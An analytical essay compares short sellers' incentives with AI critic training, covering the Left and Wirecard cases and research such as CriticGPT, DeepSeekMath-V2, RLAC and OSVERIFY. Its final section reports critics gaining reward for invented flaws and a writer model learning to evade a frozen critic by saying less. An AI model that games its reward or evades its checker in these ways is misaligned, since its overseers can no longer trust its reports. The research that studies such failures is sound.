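A retraction agreed in a settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding, because the author also has the motive of ending the lawsuit. It is still much stronger evidence than a settlement in which an accused company pays its shareholders and admits nothing. The accusation was also verifiable in Appel and Fos's sense, since the company's books could be checked for the loans. But investors couldn't see those records on the day the article appeared, and those who sold that day got nothing back when the correction came three years later.

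### What each case had to establish

| | Left | Lemelson | Farmland Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong | Misleading people about his own trading | Misstating facts about the target | Publishing false accusations about the target |
| What the accuser had to prove | Deception and intent to defraud, beyond reasonable doubt | An important misstatement, made knowingly or recklessly, more likely than not | A false statement, made knowingly or recklessly |
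| Main evidence | Trading records, private messages and television appearances | The statements, compared with testimony and documents | None tested at a trial |
| Time from publication to outcome | Almost eight years for the earliest trades | Over seven years | Almost three years |

In Benabou and Laroque's model, investors learn whether a report was right before they hear the next one. But Left could publish for years after the Cronos report before anyone charged him. A critic who fears only a court judgment therefore has a long time to profit.

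Punishing false facts gives dishonest critics a reason to be vague. Lemelson's claim about the representative was risky for him because one witness could contradict it, whereas nobody could have contradicted a remark that Promacta's future "looks bleak". This kind of liability falls most heavily on checkable allegations, which were the most likely to be right in Appel and Fos's data. It may make those allegations more accurate, but it may also make them rarer.

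Liability for half-truths about trading avoids that problem because it applies equally to vague and specific reports, but it does nothing directly to make accusations more accurate. A short seller can go to prison for hiding a plan to cover even if the fraud he exposed was real. A seller who makes a false accusation does not commit this offense if he honestly believes it and discloses every trade.

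### Whether the Left verdict deters accurate critics

Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers into silence, because they now fear prosecution for publishing negative research and closing their positions quickly. Dorsey concluded that the government dislikes the whole practice of building a large position, publishing and exiting fast. Small investors often rely on quick covering to pay for their research.

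But Left's readers relied on a stake that was already gone or soon would be. A short seller can still cover within minutes if they have told readers to expect it. In *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller* (2026), Anders, Flodr and Holt, lawyers at Wachtell Lipton, likewise describe the verdict as concerning misrepresentations about an investor's own trading, incentives and independence.

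Short sellers do earn less if they are honest about their trading plans. Suppose a share falls by 7% if readers think the seller will stay short, and by 5% if they know the seller will cover within the hour. On a $10 million position, honesty reduces the profit from $700,000 to $500,000. The other $200,000 depended on investors' mistaken belief, but if the research costs $600,000, an honest seller won't do it. Some accurate reports will therefore disappear, mainly expensive ones whose readers had relied more on the seller's stake than on the evidence.

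The more serious worry is that sellers can't tell what is illegal. Left's posts about American Airlines and his May 2019 post about Beyond Meat all gave a price target and mentioned no position. The Beyond Meat post predicted a fall from about $86 to $65, and according to the indictment, he closed about 98% of his position within 13 minutes. The jury convicted him over American Airlines and acquitted him over Beyond Meat. The acquittal shows that quick covering didn't automatically lead to a conviction, but a cautious seller comparing the posts would struggle to tell which were criminal.

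Short sellers have responded by making their warnings blunter. Muddy Waters now warns that it may cover its whole position, and Block calls the new wording the "Left Disclosure" in mild protest. Kerrisdale Capital went further soon after prosecutors charged Left. It told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of the stock just before publishing and would buy lots and lots back immediately afterwards.

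Kerrisdale's warning is hard to call a half-truth, but it does little to help readers judge a particular report. A seller who plans to hold for a year has every reason to publish the same warning, in case the price drops sharply on the first day. If all sellers publish it, readers will be right not to count on anyone's stake, but they will no longer be able to use the warning to tell who plans to stay short and who plans to leave. Some investors who finance activist short sellers are waiting for the outcome of Left's appeal before they commit more money.

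## How regulators tried to tell honest reports from distortion

A court can take years to judge a short report, while a regulator can step in within days, when the price is still moving. But the regulator then has to act before anyone has established who is right. By February 2019, journalists and short sellers had accused the payments company Wirecard of false accounting. That month the German markets regulator, BaFin, intervened on Wirecard's behalf by banning new short positions in its shares. Sixteen months later Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency.

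### Wirecard and its critics

Short sellers had been interested in Wirecard since at least 2008. That year the chairman of a German shareholder association publicly asked management about links to illegal online gambling, and the shares came under pressure. Wirecard then learned that the association's deputy chairman and another investor had bet against the shares without disclosing it. Public attention moved from the gambling payments to the hidden bets, according to FDP, Linke and Grüne's *Sondervotum* (2021), a dissenting report by three opposition parties in the German parliament. After that, Wirecard often answered criticism by attacking the critics' motives.

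The Financial Times (FT) began to question Wirecard's accounts in 2015. For example, it asked why the company had agreed to pay €330 million for a group of Indian payment businesses whose main assets had been valued a year earlier at €46 million. In early 2016 Zatarra, a firm that had never published research before, released a report that pointed to money laundering.

BaFin forwarded Zatarra's accounting allegations to the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, which carried out the initial checks on German companies' accounts. The panel examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts and found no errors. In its memo to the finance ministry, BaFin covered the allegations in one short paragraph and devoted the rest to possible market manipulation by the short sellers, noting that the suspects were mostly Israeli and British and might form an "insider ring". According to FDP, Linke and Grüne, nobody at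 BaFin systematically examined Zatarra's claims. A BaFin bank supervisor testified that Wirecard's managers had blamed short sellers for the accusations, and that he had found this plausible.

On January 30, 2019, the FT reported evidence that a senior Wirecard executive in Singapore had used forged and backdated contracts. The evidence came from a whistleblower and included a preliminary report by a law firm Wirecard had hired. By February 15, the company's shares had fallen from €167 to about €99.

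That morning a Munich prosecutor sent BaFin a fax. Wirecard's lawyer had told her that journalists at Bloomberg were demanding €6 million from the company, and would otherwise accept an offer from the FT to join its negative coverage. The story came from Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Jakubeit (2021) points out in *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin* that the lawyer had no credible witness and that the prosecutors apparently made no attempt to check the claim. Three days later BaFin announced its ban, the first in Germany to cover a single company's shares. One of the officials who wrote it later testified that she believed BaFin would not have issued it without the prosecutor's information.

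### What BaFin took as evidence

BaFin's *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019), the order that imposed the ban, cites the fall in the share price, the negative press reports, and a rise in short positions held "in particular from abroad". It also cites earlier "short attacks" on Wirecard in 2008 and 2016, but doesn't mention blackmail.

BaFin would have seen all of this even if the accusations were true. Investors who believe a well-documented report of fraud sell at once, and some of them open short positions. If anything, the rise in short selling should have made BaFin more worried about Wirecard, because Ahn and colleagues found that heavily shorted targets of fraud accusations later did worse. The episodes of 2008 and 2016 counted in Wirecard's favor only if the earlier accusations were false, and nobody had established that.

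BaFin needed an opinion from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, which had 24 hours to give one. ESMA's *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) supported the ban. ESMA considered the price fall and the short positions a threat, provided that fundamental news about the company had not caused them. Whether Wirecard's sales were real was a fundamental question, but ESMA inferred possible manipulation from the timing of the articles and trades without determining whether the articles were true. Germany's central bank had advised against the ban because it saw no danger to the wider market.

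The ban stopped investors from opening or enlarging short positions but let them keep the ones they had. It therefore did not affect a liar who had sold short before the first article and wanted to cover. Instead, it stopped people who found the FT's evidence convincing or who might have looked for more. It also hurt those who were already short and right. *Ban on Wirecard Short Sales Cost Short Sellers $450 Million* (Celarier, 2019) reports the analytics firm S3 Partners' estimate that their paper losses had reached $450 million after two days.

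Many investors took the ban as a sign that BaFin disbelieved the press. The FDP, Linke and Grüne conclude that Wirecard used this impression to raise new money and move it illegally out of the company. Jakubeit thinks that if BaFin's actions had not reassured them, many shareholders could have sold in early 2019 and saved much of their investment.

### From the criminal complaint to the collapse

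On April 10, 2019, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. By then police had raided Wirecard's offices in Singapore, so BaFin knew that the FT had been right about a criminal investigation there. Jakubeit acknowledges that BaFin could still have suspected the journalists of timing accurate articles to suit short sellers. That suspicion would have been a reason to look into their contacts and trades, but not evidence that Wirecard's accounts were reliable.

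Later that month the FT also reported that three obscure partner companies had supplied 95% of Wirecard's operating profit before depreciation in 2016. In October it published a list of 34 customers whose payments Wirecard had supposedly routed through a partner called Al Alam. Fifteen of them told the newspaper they had never heard of Al Alam, and eight had gone out of business before the payments took place. A regulator could have checked some of these allegations by telephone.

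Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved the 2018 accounts in April 2019. In June 2020 it told the company that bank confirmations for the €1.9 billion were forged. Wirecard filed for insolvency on June 25.

### What the inquiries found

ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) examined how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts, but not the short-selling ban. It criticized BaFin for reporting to the finance ministry so often and in such detail that the ministry could have influenced its decisions, but found no concrete evidence of such influence. It also found that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and that the accounting team had missed relevant press articles, even ones that sharply moved the share price.

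The German parliament's inquiry ended in June 2021. AP (2021) reports that Matthias Hauer, a lawmaker from Chancellor Merkel's party group, said the finance ministry should have stepped in over the ban. The opposition parties called the ban illegal and blamed prejudice against British and American critics. They pointed out that to believe the blackmail story, officials had to assume that journalists at two of the world's leading financial news organizations were corrupt, rather than that one executive of a company with a dubious record was lying.

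Jakubeit attributes BaFin's behavior to a bias toward its home country. National regulators are under pressure to protect successful national companies, especially when the regulators depend on their governments. One study he cites rated the German regulator's independence at 47%, against an average of 68% for national regulators. He finds too little evidence to conclude that Wirecard had captured BaFin.

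BaFin said in its defense that it had taken the FT's reporting seriously. Three days before the ban, it had asked the accounting panel to examine Wirecard's latest half-year report. Elisabeth Roegele, who signed the ban, testified that secrecy rules had kept BaFin from announcing this. The FDP, Linke and Grüne dispute her reading of the law. They also note that the panel had no forensic powers and so couldn't have settled an accusation of fraud.

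National bias may well explain why BaFin was so ready to believe Wirecard. But BaFin also treated the critics' profit motive as evidence against their claims, a mistake that an unbiased regulator could make too. Every short seller has that motive, so regulators can't use it to tell true reports from false ones. The motive is a good reason to check an accusation before acting on it, but BaFin gave that job to a body that couldn't do it.

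### Australia's advice on the first hours

In its 2021 guidance, ASIC tried to change how short sellers publish and how companies respond, instead of restricting short sales. Most of the guidance is not legally binding, and most of the short sellers who target Australian companies are based overseas.

Short sellers often publish during trading hours for maximum effect, so for a while people trade on the accusation alone. ASIC asks them to publish while the market is closed, but not shortly before it opens. If a new report moves the price during the day, ASIC wants the exchange to pause trading immediately. A target that disputes the report should ask for a trading halt and respond to every allegation in detail, with evidence where possible, before trading resumes.

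A halt makes it unprofitable to publish a lie that the target can refute within a day, because the seller can't cover before the answer arrives. It can also discourage selective reporting. In the coffee chain example, a halt that raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 70% cuts the average gain from hiding the explanation from $6.10 a share to $0.70, which is less than the $2 earned by telling the whole story.

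An accurate critic loses little from a trading halt as long as the evidence still looks good the next day. The danger is that the company uses the halt to publish a convincing lie. In March 2019 Wirecard announced that its law firm had finished investigating the Singapore allegations and had found accounting errors of €1.5 million, against turnover of €1.5 billion that year. If a company published an answer like that during a halt, it could end the matter for most investors. Halts therefore work best when someone outside the company can also check its answer.

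### Checking facts with the accused

ASIC also advises sellers to check their facts with the target before they publish. This catches honest mistakes, and it makes it hard for a seller who leaves out the target's explanation to claim that they overlooked it.

The advice to warn a company before publishing is the most harmful in the document for accurate critics, because a warning gives a fraudulent company time to destroy records, threaten witnesses or go to court. Jakubeit mentions that the FT's Dan McCrum faced legal disputes, threats and undercover operations during his years of work on Wirecard. In 2016, after the Zatarra report on Wirecard, BaFin suggested making such warnings compulsory. Critics would have had to notify companies before publishing a negative analysis, as credit rating agencies must do at least 12 hours ahead.

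As a compromise, a seller could check individual facts with the company without revealing the accusation. For instance, the seller could ask how many factories the company operates before reporting that half of them are empty. This catches fewer errors than showing the company a draft.

### Missing facts, strong language and hidden interests

ASIC tells sellers not to pick out only the facts that support their case. This is hard to enforce because readers can't see what a seller left out. ASIC's advice on interviews is easier to check. A seller who relies on interviews with a few customers or former employees should say how many people took part and who they were as a group. "Three of the four former sales managers we reached" is much stronger evidence than "former employees", and a seller who found one disgruntled person among 20 would have to admit it or lie. The risk falls mainly on sources,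 because a company can often guess who is in a small group.

The advice to avoid emotive language restricts accurate critics less, although "fraud" is sometimes the correct word. Following it would make frightening readers or triggering automated trading less profitable. But a liar can easily follow it by making a false claim about a cash balance in neutral language, and readers may trust the claim more because of its tone.

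Short sellers should also disclose their positions, any payment for the report, and whether somebody commissioned it, and update this information when they publish again. Disclosure can protect accurate critics as well as readers. In 2008, hidden bets against Wirecard let the company shift attention from gambling payments to its critics' conduct. Disclosing the bets would have given the company less of a scandal to exploit, though it would not have satisfied BaFin, which distrusted the critics' financial motive itself.

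ASIC also warns short sellers not to show reports to selected people in advance, because a report that will move the share price may be inside information. The warning makes it riskier to sell early access to hedge funds. It also takes income from honest researchers who can't afford a large short position and would otherwise charge a fund for their findings.

A strict Australian law backs the advice. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements that are likely to affect the price, even if the author didn't know the statement was false and had no reason to know. In the American cases against Lemelson and Mathews, the accuser had to prove at least recklessness. The Australian standard is easier to enforce against liars who claim to have been mistaken, but it also punishes careful people for honest errors. It discourages a critic who is 70% sure, as a high penalty for a rejected bug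 report does. Authors can't avoid liability by stating that a report isn't meant for Australians.

### The Markopolos report and the 2020 petition

On August 15, 2019, Harry Markopolos, who had publicly exposed Bernie Madoff's fraud, accused General Electric (GE) of being "a bigger fraud than Enron". He alleged $38 billion of accounting fraud, including $29 billion of hidden losses on long-term care insurance. GE's shares had closed at $9.01 the day before and fell as low as $7.76, but were above $10 by November.

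Markopolos disclosed that an unnamed third party had seen the report in advance and would pay him a share of its trading profits. He did not disclose when that party would close its position, so readers could not tell whether it would cover early or wait. If it was short a million shares, it would have made $1.25 million by covering at the day's low but lost about $1 million by waiting until the price reached $10.

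Six months later, Coffee and Mitts (2020), in *Petition for Rulemaking on Short and Distort*, used the case to ask the SEC for new rules. Twelve securities law specialists signed the petition. They called the report possibly negligent because GE's stock price had recovered, most analysts had rejected the accusation, and the report's website had gone offline. None of these facts shows whether GE's insurance losses were real. The petition also relied on Mitts's disputed data about pseudonymous articles. Its proposals don't depend on the negligence claim or the data, because they concern what short sellers tell readers about their own trades.

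One proposal is a duty to update. Sellers could still keep their positions secret, but anyone who announced a short position would have to tell readers once it no longer existed, within 24 hours or by the start of the next trading day, whichever came later. Buying call options that cancel out the bet would count as closing the position. A general warning that the seller might close the position at some point would not be enough.

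This would stop sellers from posing as committed for weeks after closing their positions. It would do little about someone who covers within the hour, since the update could arrive a day after they took their profit. It would also give sellers a reason never to mention their positions, which would deprive readers of useful information. An honest seller who does announce an exit may push the price up and hurt clients who are still short.

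Coffee and Mitts also asked the SEC to declare that a short seller who covers quickly after publishing a report can be committing fraud if he didn't specifically disclose the plan. Their petition would not have required sellers to hold their positions for any fixed time. The precedent was *Zweig v. Hearst*, a 1979 case about a newspaper columnist who recommended a stock without telling readers that he owned it and meant to sell when it rose. In 2020 they knew of no case in which the SEC had applied this idea to a short seller. The prosecutors who won Left's conviction in 2026 relied on similar reasoning without a new rule.

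### A safe harbor for sellers who name a price

To avoid scaring off honest critics, the petition proposed a safe harbor, a set of conditions that would protect a short seller from liability. The seller could freely buy back shares at or below the value given in the report, because someone who says a share is worth $30 and buys at $30 is acting on that opinion, whereas buying at $43 means paying more than they said it was worth.

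Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and a seller shorts 100,000 of them before publishing a report. Investors don't fully trust the report, so the price at first moves only 60% of the way to the value the report states. Over the next month, they check the evidence, and the price settles at $42 if the accusation is true or returns to $50 if it is false.

| Value stated in the report | Price right after publication | Profit from covering at once | Protected profit if the accusation is true | Protected profit if it is false |
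|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $47.00 | $300,000 | Up to $800,000 | None |
| $42 | $45.20 | $480,000 | $800,000 | None |
| $30 | $38.00 | $1,200,000 | None | None |

Without the rules, the seller does best by exaggerating, because a stated value of $30 brings in $1.2 million on the first day whether or not the accusation is true. With the safe harbor and liability for undisclosed covering, a seller who states $30 gets no protection at any price the shares reach. An accurate seller who states $42 can wait a month and keep $800,000 without legal risk. A liar gets no protection in any row, because the price never falls to the stated value.

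The last result depends on investors reacting cautiously. A dishonest seller could make an alarming accusation but attach a mild valuation, such as $47. If investors panic and the price falls to $43, the seller can cover at that price, stay within the safe harbor, and keep $700,000. The rule compares the seller's trades with the stated price and doesn't test whether the accusation is true. Other laws against false statements would still apply, but enforcing them is slow.

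The safe harbor also favors accurate critics of moderately overpriced companies over those who uncover the worst frauds. Coffee and Mitts acknowledge that a seller who calls a company "insolvent" or its shares worth "zero" would get no protection. Someone who correctly said in February 2019 that Wirecard was worthless would have had to wait more than a year for the price to come near zero. Such a seller could instead disclose a plan to cover early, or write that the shares were worth "no more than €60", which is true but less informative than calling them worthless.

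### Reporting short positions to the SEC

In October 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to adopt a rule requiring investment managers to report large short positions. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the rule as partly aimed at short-and-distort schemes, and notes that the two dissenting commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, doubted it would work and worried about unintended consequences. In August 2025 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the rule's economic effects but did not strike it down. That December the SEC postponed the first reports until 2028.

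The rule would raise the chance of getting caught, because the SEC could see that a manager had closed a short position while telling the public to sell, but it doesn't make any particular trade unprofitable. The public would see only totals for each company, so readers still couldn't tell whether a report's author had closed their position. The rule also doesn't apply to private individuals who trade only their own money, as many pseudonymous authors presumably do.

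Critics of the rule fear that it will discourage research into fraud. If other traders notice that short positions in an obscure company are growing, they may copy the trade before the researcher has finished building a position, which lowers the profit that pays for the research. The company may also notice and start looking for the source. The Wirecard case suggests that officials may misread the data too, since BaFin interpreted its figures on short positions as an attack from abroad.

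### The petition for Andrew Left

In January 2025, after the SEC and prosecutors had charged Left but before his trial, his lawyers asked the SEC for rules on how long someone who comments publicly on a share has to wait before trading it (Rosen and Homer, 2025, *Petition for Rulemaking*). They complained that the SEC had called trades "immediate" even when they came minutes, hours, days or weeks after a comment. They argued that an ordinary investor who praises Apple online can't tell when it is safe to sell or whether selling a tenth of the position would matter.

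They have a point about the uncertainty. A fixed waiting period would be clear, and any lie that the target could refute before the period ended would be unprofitable. But it would expose honest short sellers to a short squeeze while the law prevented them from covering. It would also protect a liar who waited the required day and then covered.

The petition also suggests that the SEC could exempt trades of less than, say, 25% of a position. Suppose a seller with a $40 million short position covers just under $10 million of it after a 7% fall, for a profit of nearly $700,000. If the company then refutes the report and the price returns to where it started, the seller keeps that profit and breaks even on the rest. If the price instead rises to 5% above its starting point, the seller loses about $1.5 million on the remaining $30 million. A dishonest seller would therefore still risk a loss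 under the exemption, as long as the seller had to hold the rest until the company could respond.

The lawyers' request about disclaimers is harder to defend. They wanted a truthful statement about possible trading to rule out enforcement, while Coffee and Mitts wanted the SEC to reject such general warnings. Protecting a notice as vague as "may trade at any time" would not make any form of deception less profitable. The SEC could reasonably protect a specific statement, such as "we have placed orders to cover half our position today", because readers can discount the report accordingly. Rosen and Homer also asked the SEC to focus on people who make false statements about companies. That would keep accurate critics from being punished for their trading, but sellers could again mislead readers about their stake if everything they wrote about the target was true.

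## Experiments that reward AI critics for confirmed flaws

An activist short seller can profit before anyone checks the accusation, but the developer of an AI critic can withhold the reward until a person, a program or another model has examined the alleged flaw. Developers have tried rewarding critics for a human rater's approval, a correct overall verdict, a specific flaw that a validator confirms, and advice that leads to a successful repair. Under each of these rules, a critic can still earn some reward without finding a real flaw, so much depends on who checks its work and what they can see.

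### Paying for a rater's approval

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, on raters' opinions of its critiques, and had contractors plant bugs so the raters would have specific flaws to look for. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to check for.

A contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked three model-written critiques of the program alongside their own description of the bug. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions.

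The trained critic caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers with a median of five years' experience in Python, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred the critic's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had made the bugs itself. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs. Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse, even on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

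A planted bug helps the rater judge only the claim that describes it. If a critique makes three other claims, the rater still has to judge those unaided. CriticGPT made fewer invented or trivial complaints than ChatGPT, but many more than human reviewers did.

Training also made the critic more cautious, and on natural bugs it could be less thorough than ChatGPT. To control how thorough it was, McAleese and colleagues had the system generate 28 critiques and pick the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticized. Suppose one critique has two comments and a predicted rating of 1.0, and another has five comments and a rating of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins, 1.9 to 1.6. A larger bonus therefore leads the system to report more real bugs and more spurious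 ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training other models.

When human contractors could edit CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted some of its comments. The resulting critiques covered about as many bugs as the model's own, with fewer false or trivial complaints.

Another experiment gives a rough estimate of how often CriticGPT was right when nobody had planted flaws. It reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it alleged a problem, a second person read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The critic found problems that people had missed, but reviewers rejected about three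 quarters of its allegations or judged them minor. Some of the 24% may reflect persuasion, because these reviewers read the critique before judging the answer.

### Paying for the right score

A developer can avoid relying on raters' impressions by paying the critic only when its overall verdict matches an expert's. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began this way with mathematical proofs. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists its errors and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians had already scored the proofs used in training, and the critic earned

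format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|),

where format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

On a flawed proof, this formula pays in full for the right score even if the critic has invented every error on its list. Judging short sellers by how many of their targets are delisted has the same weakness, since a company can fail for reasons its accuser never mentioned. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score. Its rating became a third factor:

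reward = format × score accuracy × meta-verifier's rating.

The rating is 0 if all the alleged errors are false, 0.5 if only some are, and normally 1 if all are real. Take a proof that assumes in step 4 what it is supposed to prove, so that the experts gave it 0. The critic might respond in any of these ways:

| Critique | Reward without the rating | Reward with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error in step 4 and gives 0 | 1 | 1 |
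| Identifies it, invents another in step 2, and gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mentions only the invented error and gives 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong and gives 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the rating, the first three critiques earn the same, so training gives the critic no reason to prefer the true one.

The meta-verifier is instructed to accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, so the only penalty for missing a flaw comes from giving the wrong score. If the experts gave the proof 0.5, a critic that finds nothing earns 0.5, while one that gives the right score for an invented reason earns nothing if the meta-verifier catches it. But a critic that is confident a proof deserves 0 and can't find the flaw has an incentive to invent one, because approving the proof would earn 0 and an invented error earns a reward if the meta-verifier misses it.

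With the third factor, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and the scores stayed equally accurate. This is encouraging, but the meta-verifier itself produced the quality figure. A critic trained to get high ratings from a particular model will probably get them, partly by being right and partly by avoiding whatever that model rates poorly. Ratings by mathematicians who took no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

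A separate experiment supports the idea with a better measure. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one critic with a reward for the verdict alone and another with a reward that also depended on its reasons. The model that graded the reasons could see an expert's analysis of each proof, and its grades agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the first critic rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones and the second 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. Rewarding the reasons therefore improved the verdicts too, although the set was small and the difference was fewer than five proofs.

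Kong and colleagues also measured how often AI models reject an invalid proof for a wrong or incomplete reason. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' closely enough. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had a faulty explanation. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error. A validator that checks only whether an alleged error exists would accept many of these complaints, because the proof does contain the omission.

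The mix of training cases mattered more than the reward. When Kong and colleagues added more expert-labelled proofs, most of which were invalid, the critic rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones. A critic that mostly sees flawed work in training can get a high reward by objecting to everything. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired versions. After that, the critic accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and still rejected 77.0% of invalid ones.

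### Paying for one confirmed flaw

*RLAC* (2025) ties the critic's reward more closely to the flaw it claims to find. One model writes a short biography or a program, and the critic has to name one specific flaw in it. A validator checks only that claim. If the flaw is real, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models then train on the result, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses as the writer corrects the old ones.

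For biographies, the critic quotes a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein was born in New York City, and gives the number of the sentence that contains it. The validator first checks that the sentence makes this statement, then looks it up in Wikipedia. Without the first check, the critic could earn a reward by refuting a false statement that the writer never made.

For programs, the critic supplies an input that it expects to cause a failure. The validator runs both the program and a reference solution on that input and confirms a bug if their outputs differ. A model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept only those that passed nearly all the existing tests. If the reference is wrong and the program is right, the critic is rewarded for a false accusation, so it could become good at finding bugs in the reference solutions instead of the programs.

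In eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters, *RLAC* raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% using 439,000. The gains on code were smaller, with one model's average score across several programming tests rising from 55.1 to 56.6.

Another experiment replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. Training with the real validator had raised the share of correct facts in a smaller model's biographies from 61.9% to 81.7%, but with random verdicts the share ended at 60.7%. The whole gain therefore depended on the validator. A consistent blind spot would be a worse failure than random verdicts, because the critic could learn to exploit it.

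By the 16th round of training on biographies, about 60% of the statements that *RLAC*'s critic picked out as false were true, so the critic was not reliable on its own. This was partly because the writer was making fewer mistakes by then, and partly because the instructions require the critic to name exactly one error per text, even if the text has none. The critic gets no reward for a failed accusation, but it would not get more by reporting no errors. False accusations do little harm in training because a validator checks each accusation before it affects anything.

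When the researchers froze the critic and trained only the writer, the writer learned to evade the critic. In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. In the biography experiment, the writer that faced a frozen critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right, 82.5% against 81.7%, but it included about a fifth fewer facts, having partly learned to avoid criticism by saying less.

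### Separating the search from the check

Proof checking has the same tension between finding more flaws and raising fewer false alarms. A simple rule is to ask an AI judge about a proof 16 times and reject the proof if any answer is negative. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on proofs from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. So many valid proofs received at least one negative answer that the rule exceeded even a 10% limit on false rejections.

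Their own system, OSVERIFY, uses separate components to find errors and to check them. A proposer reads the whole proof, splits it into two parts and then splits those again, looking for errors at every level. It should miss as few errors as possible, so it may raise many false alarms. A validator then examines each alleged error separately 16 times, each time labeling it unreal, minor or substantial. The system rejects the proof if the validator labels any single error substantial often enough.

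The proposer receives no training, so it has no reward to exploit. Only the validator is trained, and it earns 1 when it correctly says whether an alleged error is substantial and 0 otherwise. If the proof is valid, the correct answer is always that the error is not substantial. If the proof is invalid, some alleged errors may still be false, so Nie and colleagues had an untrained copy of the validator check each one five times with access to the official solution. They kept an error as substantial only if at least three of the five checks agreed, and discarded the rest.

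Without that extra check, the validator would earn a reward for endorsing false accusations against bad proofs. The first DeepSeekMath-V2 reward had the same flaw. When Nie and colleagues left the check out, the trained system rejected 84.8% of invalid Putnam proofs, down from 89.6%.

They compare systems by how much expert time they save. If a share p of all candidate proofs is valid, and the system rejects a share R of the invalid ones and wrongly rejects a share W of the valid ones, then the number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid proof found is

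1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / [p(1 − W)].

If 5% of candidates are valid and the system wrongly rejects 5% of those, the formula simplifies to 1 + 20(1 − R). The table applies it to Nie and colleagues' results with the model gpt-oss-120b. Voting means asking the model about the whole proof 16 times and rejecting it if enough answers are negative.

| Method | Invalid Putnam proofs rejected | Reviews per valid proof | Invalid research-level proofs rejected | Reviews per valid proof |
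|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 13.3 | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVERIFY | 70.4% | 6.9 | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVERIFY with trained validator | 89.6% | 3.1 | 62.3% | 8.5 |

Without a filter, the expert would read 20 proofs for every valid one. Voting 64 times rejected no more of the invalid Putnam proofs than voting 16 times.

The Putnam figures probably overstate the system's performance a little. The set contains only 58 invalid and 50 valid proofs, so a 5% limit allows just two wrong rejections, and Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they tested. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid proofs. The version with the untrained validator still rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones, which is within the limit. Voting, with its threshold set the same way, rejected no proofs of either kind.

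The origin of the proofs is harder to correct for. All the valid Putnam proofs are official solutions, while AI models wrote all the invalid ones, so a system could get some verdicts right by recognizing the style. The research-level set mixes human and AI authors, and there the trained validator improved on the untrained one by only about four percentage points. On a third set of competition problems, training brought no improvement. A validator can only confirm errors that the proposer raises, and the untrained validator was already confirming nearly all the useful ones.

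Nie and colleagues deliberately used weaker models than the best available, to imitate problems that are too hard for the critic to solve. In the most realistic test of OSVERIFY, they ran it with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Mathematicians confirmed that it had found real mistakes in all 11, although the main results survived correction. But Nie and colleagues count only the confirmed mistakes, not the complaints that the mathematicians dismissed, so the test shows that OSVERIFY can find real errors but not how much of the experts' time it wastes.

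### Paying for repairs

A critic's reward can also depend on what happens when someone follows its advice. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called CTRL. A model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the model revises it. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and nobody checks whether the critique itself is true.

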